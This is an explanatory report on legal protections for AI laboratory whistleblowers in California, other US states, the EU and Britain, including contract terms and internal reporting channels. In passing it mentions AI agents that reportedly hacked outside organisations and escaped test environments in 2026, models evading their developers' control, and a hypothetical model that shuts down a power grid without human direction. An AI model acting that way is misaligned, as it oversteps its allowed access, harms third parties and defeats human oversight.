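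Anthropic had similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had already signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against staff who raised safety concerns. Anthropic has since gone public, which has reduced another source of pressure, because employees of a listed company can usually sell vested shares without the company's help once any initial restrictions end.

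Google DeepMind's British contracts contain some of the strictest terms now known. Andreas Kirsch made public a lifetime ban on criticising the company, which he wrote has no exemption for protected disclosures. For new hires, Google lifted only the post-employment ban, International Business Times reports, so they may still be unable to criticise the company while they work there. British law voids such a ban where it would block a protected disclosure, but one employee said an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people.

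TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that keep some DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year after they leave, which makes it harder to resign in protest. California generally does not enforce such clauses.

Much less is known about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scores laboratories on whether they state publicly that their agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition that AIWI cites, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, and OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. Their contracts may contain one, but an applicant cannot tell from public sources.

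Some of Google's British staff want the company to delete the lifetime ban from existing contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. They are right to ask, because a later executive could withdraw the promise not to enforce it, but a signed amendment would bind the company. Applicants have a better chance of negotiating before they accept a job, so they should ask to see the standard exit agreement and the share plan along with the offer.

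## Which disclosures United States law protects

No single federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI describes a patchwork of industry-specific federal statutes, state laws and judge-made rules. Railway workers and food company staff have their own federal whistleblower laws, but AI laboratory staff do not, because Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Their reports are protected only if another law covers them, and the most important of these laws are in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

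### The lawyer's test

A lawyer would ask a laboratory worker five questions before she reported anything:

- Who are you? An employee, a contractor and a former employee may have different rights, and so may employees in different states.
- What does your information show: a breach of the law, a danger to the public or a fraud on investors?
- What do you believe, and what evidence do you have for it?
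- Who will receive the report?
- Which single law fits all of these answers?

Many people fail on the last question. An employee cannot combine one statute's list of people with another's list of dangers, so a report can meet some requirements of three laws and still not be protected under any of them.

A whistleblower can be mistaken and still be protected, because most of these laws require only a reasonable belief. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, define this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. Suppose a tester reports an alarming result that her colleagues later trace to a bug in the test. She should keep her protection if a competent tester would have trusted the result at the time. A rumour from another team would probably not be enough to support a reasonable belief.

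### California's general law and its gap

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry and job. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, they may report a breach of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or testify before a public body. They need reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The section also forbids retaliation.

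The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. Ganz and Koch warn that employers in some other states can argue that a tester who raised a concern was merely doing her work. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation. A laboratory therefore cannot defend a dismissal by showing that the manager had already seen the test result.

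The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it does not cover dangers that break no law. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for staff at a California university, also lists unsafe working conditions as something employees may report. That category concerns the safety of employees, not the public, so it does not cover the risk that a model could help someone attack a city.

SB 53 has narrowed this gap by creating new legal duties. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, and no frontier developer may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen point out that any California-based employee can report such a breach under section 1102.5. An engineer who has never worked on safety could therefore report that his company skipped a test it had promised to run.

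### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. It limits this protection to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but a product manager or an engineer who makes models faster probably does not. Because the definition depends on responsibilities rather than job titles, a research engineer who regularly reviews risk assessments could argue that she is covered, and a written record of those duties would help her.

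The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a “specific and substantial danger” to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

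- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This provision does not cover risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also does not cover risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so a tester who objects to a lawful military use of a model cannot rely on it. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

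The Act does not set a minimum probability. A tester who thinks there is a 1% chance of a thousand deaths may have found a material risk, but her employer's lawyers could dispute it. She doesn't have to show that the model is above the 10^26 threshold. The whistleblower rules refer to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, so they also cover a smaller model if its maker is a frontier developer.

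Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects a tester's reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and most state bodies, including the Office of Emergency Services. A tester could easily report to that office by mistake, because the same Act requires that office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. If she warns it about a dangerous but lawful release, she may lose the protection she would have had by telling the Attorney General. If she reports a breach of the law, section 1102.5 protects a report to any government agency.

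Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Attorney General may later send an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor cannot obtain it with a records request.

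Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can display a notice at work, give new staff an equivalent notice and send one periodically to remote staff. Alternatively, it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. Developers do not have to notify other staff, who may not know that section 1102.5 lets them report breaches of the same Act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

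A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court may order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must meet a demanding standard of proof in its defense. She can also ask for a temporary order, for example to keep her job until the case ends. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

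This temporary relief may be worth more to her than a payment several years later, especially if she is about to receive shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57%, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, was equity. Whistleblower statutes do not explicitly cover lost equity, though Ganz and Koch think earlier cases make it likely that an employee could recover it.

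SB 53's fine of up to $1 million applies to failures such as false statements, missing reports and breaches of a safety framework, but not to retaliation. Section 1102.5 has a separate penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee. A large laboratory could easily afford that penalty, so the greater deterrents are probably the lawsuit and the evidence that might come out in court.

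### Reports about fraud on investors

Two federal laws protect staff who report that a company has deceived investors. One, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, covers listed companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. It protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting certain kinds of fraud or a breach of SEC rules. She can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor or someone in the company with authority to investigate. A company cannot force her to take a claim under this Act to private arbitration.

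The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies and can give an employee double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have already reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. The Act therefore does not protect someone at a private laboratory who tells only her manager and is fired for it.

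Neither law protects a disclosure just because it concerns a danger to the public. Suppose a publicly traded laboratory tells investors that its new model passed every safety test, when it had failed one badly enough to delay the release. An employee could reasonably suspect fraud, because a delay would affect the company's income. If the company had told investors about the failed test and released the model anyway, the danger might be just as great, but the employee would have no fraud to report.

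The main whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is about fraud. Business groups exaggerated the law's protection when they opposed SB 53. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that it protects people who report safety violations or substantial dangers to public health. The wording about danger resembles the Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal law that covers government employees. A tester at the federal government's own AI testing centre who warns about a lawful but dangerous model may therefore have protection that many engineers at the company lack.

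### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's general whistleblower law may protect laboratory staff better than SB 53 does. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to come from AI or threaten a minimum number of deaths. Staff can report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to the authorities. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger to the public.

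The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no anti-retaliation rule of its own. The California committee wrote that the act protected employees and contractors, but relied on an earlier version of the bill. New York staff will still benefit indirectly, because they will be able to report a breach of RAISE as a breach of the law under section 740.

In Illinois, the general law is again broader than the AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a covered employee as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. National Law Review reports that the Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that it bans retaliation against covered employees but lets only the state Attorney General enforce it. However, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the Act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect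 good-faith reports of violations.

That older Whistleblower Act covers employees throughout Illinois. According to LawAI, it protects someone who believes in good faith that her employer's activities pose a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. An Illinois employee who wants to sue the company herself will therefore probably use the older law. She may also have few breaches of the new law to report at first, because the duty to write and follow a safety framework doesn't start until 2028.

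Connecticut's law has been in force since 1 October 2026, though large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous internal channel. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) explains that the law covers companies above the same computing threshold as the California and New York laws. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a model's escape from human control counts as a catastrophic risk only if the employee can also point to a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, a summary by a business association, lists loss of control among the risks, which could mislead an employee who relied on it.

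The Connecticut law is also awkwardly worded. It forbids rules, policies and contracts that allow a company to retaliate, but does not directly forbid a manager from dismissing a whistleblower when no such policy exists. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) treats an amended version of the bill as a ban on disciplining whistleblowers, which is probably what lawmakers intended. The state can seek a court order against a company that violates the law, but the fine is at most $1,000 per violation, a small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee may do better under Connecticut's existing whistleblower law, which CBIA called robust when it argued for limits on the new one.

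### Five people who know about the same danger

Suppose a publicly traded laboratory in San Francisco is a large frontier developer, and its tests show that its new model could shut down a regional power grid without human direction. The company decides to release the model. Four people report this to California's Attorney General, and a former employee posts the test result on her website. The last column of the table adds a report to the SEC.

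| Person | The company has broken no law | The company lied about the risk or broke its safety framework | The company misled investors, and the person also tells the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect her | Federal law protects that report |
| Engineer outside the safety team | No clear protection | Section 1102.5 protects him | Federal law protects that report |
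| Self-employed contractor | No clear protection | Probably no protection under these California laws | Federal law may protect that report |
| Outside evaluator's employee | No clear protection | Section 1102.5 restrains her own employer but not the laboratory | Federal law may protect that report |
| Former employee who posts publicly | No protection for the post | No protection for the post | Federal law may protect the SEC report but not the post |

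The engineer should compare the company's public statements and safety framework with what it did. If he reasonably believes that they conflict, his case moves from the second column to the third, and he gains protection. Otherwise he may have to rely on a judge-made rule that forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate established public policy. LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether this rule will apply.

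The contractor should check whether he is legally an employee. California decides this mainly by how people work, so someone who works full-time under the laboratory's direction may be an employee despite what his contract says. Section 1102.5 could then cover him, as could SB 53 if he also works on safety.

Section 1102.5 can protect the evaluator's employee from dismissal by her own organisation, because a report about another company's conduct can qualify for protection. But the laboratory could stop sending models to the evaluator or end its contract. Her managers may therefore want her to stay silent even if they agree with her, and all her colleagues could lose work because of her report.

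The company can no longer fire the former employee, but it could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a security problem, so Ganz and Koch go too far when they describe legal protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States. However, the law that protected him as a government employee does not cover laboratory staff. If the former employee suspected a breach of the law, she would have had a better claim to trade secret immunity had she gone to the Attorney General first.

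These answers would change if the five worked elsewhere. In the laboratory's New York office, state law could protect both the engineer and the contractor for reporting the danger, even if the company had broken no law. California's rules may not cover an employee who works remotely from a state with weaker laws, even if her employer is based in California.

### Why SB 53 covers so few people and harms

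Critics think SB 53 leaves out too many people who know about dangers. Ganz and Koch want whistleblower laws for AI to include contractors, former employees, job applicants, board members and the staff of outside evaluators. They also want the laws to cover serious dangers, whatever their cause.

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors. In September 2025, lawmakers removed that protection and a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly committee said the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. It acknowledged that the Act would not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses).

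The three business groups wanted the whistleblower rules to be narrower still. They argued that California should not write a special law for one industry, and that existing laws gave everyone a clear standard because they applied to illegal conduct. They thought a "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective because people in research often disagree about what counts as a risk.

The list of dangers also reflects advice from California's expert working group, which had told lawmakers to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies. The committee explained that each danger on the list would once have required expert knowledge. For example, a frontier model might guide someone through making a deadly germ, whereas a search engine can find pages about them.

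The list still leaves out some serious harms. LawAI, in its analysis of an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that is very effective at helping terrorists build conventional explosives. The enacted list doesn't cover conventional explosives either. An employee who reported such a model would probably have no protection under either statute unless the company had lied to the public about it, in which case section 1102.5 might protect her for reporting a breach of consumer protection law.

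The requirement for a single incident also excludes harm spread across many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in separate conversations, no single incident would involve more than 50 people. The dangers SB 53 covers also do not include harmful manipulation, such as a large campaign to deceive voters, though Kodama and Chen list it among the risks that companies must assess under the EU's Code of Practice.

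The business groups' concern about clarity is reasonable, because a tester and her manager can honestly disagree about whether a danger is substantial. But New York and Illinois already use similar words for employers in every industry, so California could have used a broader standard for a few laboratories. Excluding contractors is harder to defend, because managers and the Attorney General can receive a contractor's report without revealing the company's secrets, and the report is just as useful as one from an employee.

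The concession on contractors may have helped SB 53 to pass, but there is little evidence that it was necessary. Supporters might cite Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a much tougher bill, as evidence that a broader bill would have failed. But in the parts of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models and ignoring how people use them, not for protecting whistleblowers. LawAI also found that whistleblower protection was less controversial than other kinds of AI regulation, even among people in the industry who usually oppose regulation.

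### Claims under SB 53 and federal pre-emption

The public cannot easily tell how often people use SB 53's whistleblower rules. Employees' reports are confidential, and a dispute that goes to private arbitration may never become public. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without naming the people or companies. The summary may omit lawsuits, because an employee can sue over an internal report that she never sent to the Attorney General.

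OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 could lead to an early test of the law. The researchers would need to show that they were covered employees in California and had made a protected report. If one of them showed both, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was a pretext.

Federal law could also override, or pre-empt, SB 53. The Act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. The contract exception could affect staff on classified government projects. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In late 2026, several AI bills were still pending in Congress.

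Any of those bills could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning it. If Congress overrode state rules for frontier models, staff in California could lose SB 53's protection for warnings about danger, along with the legal duties whose breach they can now report. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to employers in every industry. But an employee who wanted to report a dangerous model would again have to find another law that the company had broken.

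## Which disclosures European and British law protect

European Union law protects more kinds of people than California's rules do, but only when they report a breach of EU law. British law covers fewer kinds of people than EU law and gives them fewer places to report, but it also protects warnings about dangers that involve no breach of the law. The difference matters to laboratory staff in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and several American companies have offices.

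### Who can use the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. The directive is addressed to governments, so a worker who suffers retaliation normally relies on national law in court.

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, and staff who report after they leave.

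The Directive also protects colleagues, relatives and organisations connected with the whistleblower. If an employee of an outside evaluator reported a laboratory, the laboratory could not lawfully punish the evaluator by ending its contract early, because the Directive counts the early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. California's rules have no such protection.

A whistleblower's report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within those areas. She can report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. The Directive does not override national rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality.

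### Channels, deadlines and going public

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then three months to tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it. Each country must also name authorities that accept reports. The same deadlines apply to these authorities, except that they can take six months to respond in justified cases. A worker can report to an authority without telling her employer first.

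A whistleblower can go public and stay protected if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action by its deadline. Her employer's silence alone is not enough. She can go public without first reporting to her employer or an authority if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She can also do so if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company, or if reporting to it would put her at risk of retaliation.

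The normal route is slow. Suppose an employee reports internally on 1 March and the company takes all the time it is allowed to reply. If the reply on 8 June doesn't satisfy her and she reports to an authority the next day, she may have to wait until September, or December in a complicated case, before she can safely speak to the public. The laboratory could have released the model months before then.

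The Directive makes retaliation easier for her to prove. She has to show that she made a report and was then harmed, for instance by a demotion. The court then presumes that the report caused the harm, and the company must prove that it had a justified reason for its action. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the demotion.

Employers cannot remove these rights by contract, even with an arbitration clause. A whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to expose the breach. She can still face prosecution if she committed a crime to get the information. Countries must also penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

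### How Article 87 brings in the AI Act

Under *Article 87* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Directive covers reports of infringements of the Act and the people who make them. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date under *Article 113*.

The main duties of general-purpose model providers had begun a year earlier. During that year, an employee who reported her company for breaking the AI Act had no guarantee of protection. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) relays the European Commission's position that the Directive did not yet apply automatically, but could cover an AI problem that also broke rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act was itself a product safety law and therefore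 already covered.

That argument now matters mainly for older reports. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for people working in AI gives the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity in a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Such a report would now be covered as a suspected breach of Article 55. Some of the Act's other duties, including many of those for high-risk systems, do not start until December 2027 or later, so there may be no breach of them to report yet.

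### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office opened the European Commission's online *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises, can use it to submit reports in any official EU language and attach documents.

A whistleblower does not have to give her name. She receives a secure inbox where she can answer officials' questions anonymously. Pingen explains that the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and decide within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

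According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice. An anonymous whistleblower could also reveal her identity by describing a meeting that only four people attended. The Directive would still protect her from retaliation if her employer identified her.

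The AI Office also has a complaints tool, which an employee could easily choose by mistake. It requires the complainant's name and contact details and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The whistleblower tool is therefore the better channel for a laboratory employee.

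The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have reported a laboratory or whether any report has led to an investigation. Under the Directive, member states are to provide annual statistics, where available, on reports to their own authorities, but this provision does not cover reports to the AI Office.

The Office at least has more capacity to act than when the tool opened. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission can interview company staff during investigations.

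### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain did not have to implement the Directive because its transition out of the EU ended in December 2020, a year before the deadline. It relies instead on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added protection for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

The Act protects a "qualifying disclosure", which is one that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The kinds most relevant to AI are crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate attempts to conceal any of these. The wrongdoing can take place abroad, and the law it breaks can be foreign. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts.

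How much more she has to show depends on whom she tells:

- **Her employer, or a lawyer for legal advice:** a qualifying disclosure to her employer needs no further test, and the Act also protects what she tells a lawyer in order to get advice.
- **A prescribed person:** this is a body that the government has listed for reports on particular subjects, such as the Information Commissioner for data protection. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its remit and that her allegation is substantially true.
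- **Anyone else, such as a journalist or a foreign regulator:** she must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must normally have raised the matter already with her employer or a prescribed person, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

No specialist AI body appears to be on the list of prescribed persons. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so a laboratory employee who took a warning there would probably have to meet the same conditions as if she had told a journalist. She might argue that a dangerous model falls within the remit of the Health and Safety Executive, which covers some risks that work creates for the public but was not set up to evaluate AI models.

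The Act covers employees, agency workers and some contractors. It generally excludes the genuinely self-employed, and job applicants outside a few sectors such as the health service. A dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the main reason for it, but tribunals do not presume this just because the dismissal followed a report. A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure.

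### A London employee and a false answer to Brussels

Suppose a California company tells the AI Office that an outside evaluator had four weeks to test its new model, but an engineer in its London office knows that the evaluator had three days.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the formal requests for information that the AI Office began sending to model providers in August 2026. Under EU law, a company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply, so the engineer may have a breach to report. Her protection depends on where she works and which law governs her job.

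| Law | If she tells her manager | If she tells the AI Office | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably no protection | She can use the tool, but probably has no protection from retaliation | Whether an Irish or other EU contract would protect her |
| British | Protected | Protected if she meets the conditions for telling an outsider | Whether it was reasonable to go to the AI Office first |
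| Californian | Probably no protection | Probably no protection | Whether California's rules reach an employee abroad |

Where the company made its false statement does not determine whether EU law protects her. AIWI explains that people outside the EU can use the AI Office's tool but do not gain the Directive's protection from retaliation. She might be protected if her contract were with the company's Irish subsidiary and under Irish law. Koivula and Koch think that someone who works outside the EU on an EU employment contract is covered. A court could still have to decide whether Irish law protects her, so she should ask a lawyer before relying on it.

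British law is her best protection. It applies to people who ordinarily work in Britain, even if their contract names California law. It protects her as soon as she tells a manager that the answer was false. The AI Office is not a prescribed person, so a report to it must meet the stricter conditions. Her safest course is to raise the matter internally, keep a lawful record of doing so, and go to the AI Office if the company does not correct its answer. If she has good reason to think that managers would punish her, she may be able to skip the internal report.

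California's protection is doubtful for two reasons. Kodama and Chen describe its whistleblower rules as covering California-based employees, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law, not of the EU's AI Act. A colleague in San Francisco would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second. He would be better protected if the false answer also broke SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and its management.

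If the engineer moved permanently to the company's Paris office, French law would normally govern her protection. The same report to the AI Office could then qualify for protection under the Directive, even if she had not first raised the concern internally.

### Uneven national laws

Because each country writes its own law to implement the Directive, people who make the same report in different countries may have different rights. Koivula and Koch note that all member states had adopted a law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found weaknesses in several of these laws, including in the subjects they covered and their protection against retaliation. Rules on going public also vary, and many countries treat it as a last resort.

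Another difficulty is that countries may be slow to include the AI Act in their whistleblower laws. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not named an authority to receive reports about AI, although many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. They suggested that reports to national authorities would probably have the strongest protection. The Directive does extend the same protection to reports to EU bodies, which now include the AI Office, but an employee still has to find out how her own country's courts would apply it.

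### Dangers that break no listed law

The Directive protects reports of breaches, but a model can be dangerous without a breach. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee can therefore report that her company ignored a serious danger. If the company studied the danger carefully and concluded that it was acceptable, she may only be disagreeing with its judgement.

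The EU's Code of Practice goes further by covering disclosures that do not allege a breach of the law. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories promise not to retaliate against people who give competent authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. But this is a commitment by the companies that signed, and an employee may not be able to sue if a company breaks it.

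British law is better suited to these cases because a danger to health or safety can qualify by itself. The tester in the bioweapon example could report the danger to her manager in London without identifying a law that the company had broken. However, the danger must be present or likely, and in *Kraus v Penna* the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A company could argue that a 1% chance of a catastrophe does not meet this standard. The tester could reply that releasing the model already endangers people, even if an attack remains improbable.

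EU law may also not protect disclosures about models under development. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether an employee can safely report a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations in summer 2026, and that the cases raise doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. An employee who reported a similar escape could argue that she had reasonable grounds to think the Act applied, since the EU is itself investigating that question. If the EU decides that the Act does not apply, that argument will be much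 harder to make for later reports.

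## Reporting a concern inside the company

A laboratory employee with a concern can speak to her manager or use a formal channel, such as a hotline or an online form. The value of a formal channel depends largely on who reads her report and whether they can act on it.

### A report's path through a sound system

Suppose a tester discovers that her manager removed several failed runs from the results he sent to the laboratory's safety committee. On 1 June she files a report through an online form run by an outside contractor. The form has no field for her name. She receives a case number and a private inbox, where the company can ask her questions without learning who she is.

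Her report should bypass her manager, and preferably also the executives who want to release the model and the lawyers who would defend the company in court. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of both groups and answers to the board, ideally with an option to write to the board directly. The investigator needs enough technical knowledge to understand the test logs and enough authority to obtain them. It is safest to copy the logs before interviewing the manager, so that nobody can alter them first. It is also safest to question the whole team, so that the questions don't point to one person.

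The EU directive's deadlines would give the company until 8 September to tell her what it was doing about the report. If the company planned to release the model on 20 June, an answer in September would come too late to affect the release. A sound system therefore needs someone who can delay a release while the investigator checks a serious report.

The tester should then hear what the investigator found and what the company will change, even if she can't learn how it disciplined her manager. If she thinks the investigator missed something, she should be able to appeal to directors who are not executives. The company should keep the report, the evidence and the reasons for its decision, so that the board can notice when several people have complained about the same manager and a court can later establish what the company knew.

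### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel for the safety staff it covers. According to the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they can use it to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The company must then:

- update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on any action it has taken
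- share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses

A report made in early January might therefore not reach the directors until the end of March. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require an independent investigator or an appeal. A company could tell the tester every month that it was still investigating, and release the model in the meantime. A company cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to run the channel unless it promised one in its published safety framework.

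An employee can use the channel if she has a good-faith belief, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion can therefore report it through the channel and have no protection under the Act if her manager identifies her.

It is unclear how many companies have this duty. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* states that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Anthropic evidently expects the Act to apply to it too, since it has published a compliance framework for the Act.

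The EU's Code of Practice adds some softer duties. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories promise to maintain channels for raising concerns, let staff challenge decisions about risk, and remind workers of the whistleblower policy every year. Meta did not sign the code.

### What the laboratories have published

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is much longer and separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", such as unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards or a failure to follow the company's safety framework.

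OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days, checks that the team handling the case has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact the employee who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished them.

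When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI reviews it, but says this review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but this part of the policy sets no deadline.

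A decision to release a dangerous model could pass this review if the decision-makers knew all the facts. OpenAI treats intentional breaches of its safety policies as misconduct, so an employee who suspects one has a better chance of getting an investigation if she says so explicitly in her report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (breaches of its safety policy only) | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
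| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents and contractors | Staff, and apparently some research partners | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| What about | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| To whom | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
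| Anonymity | Yes, through the hotline | Yes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised for good-faith reports | Promised | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Regular statistics | None | None | None | None | None |

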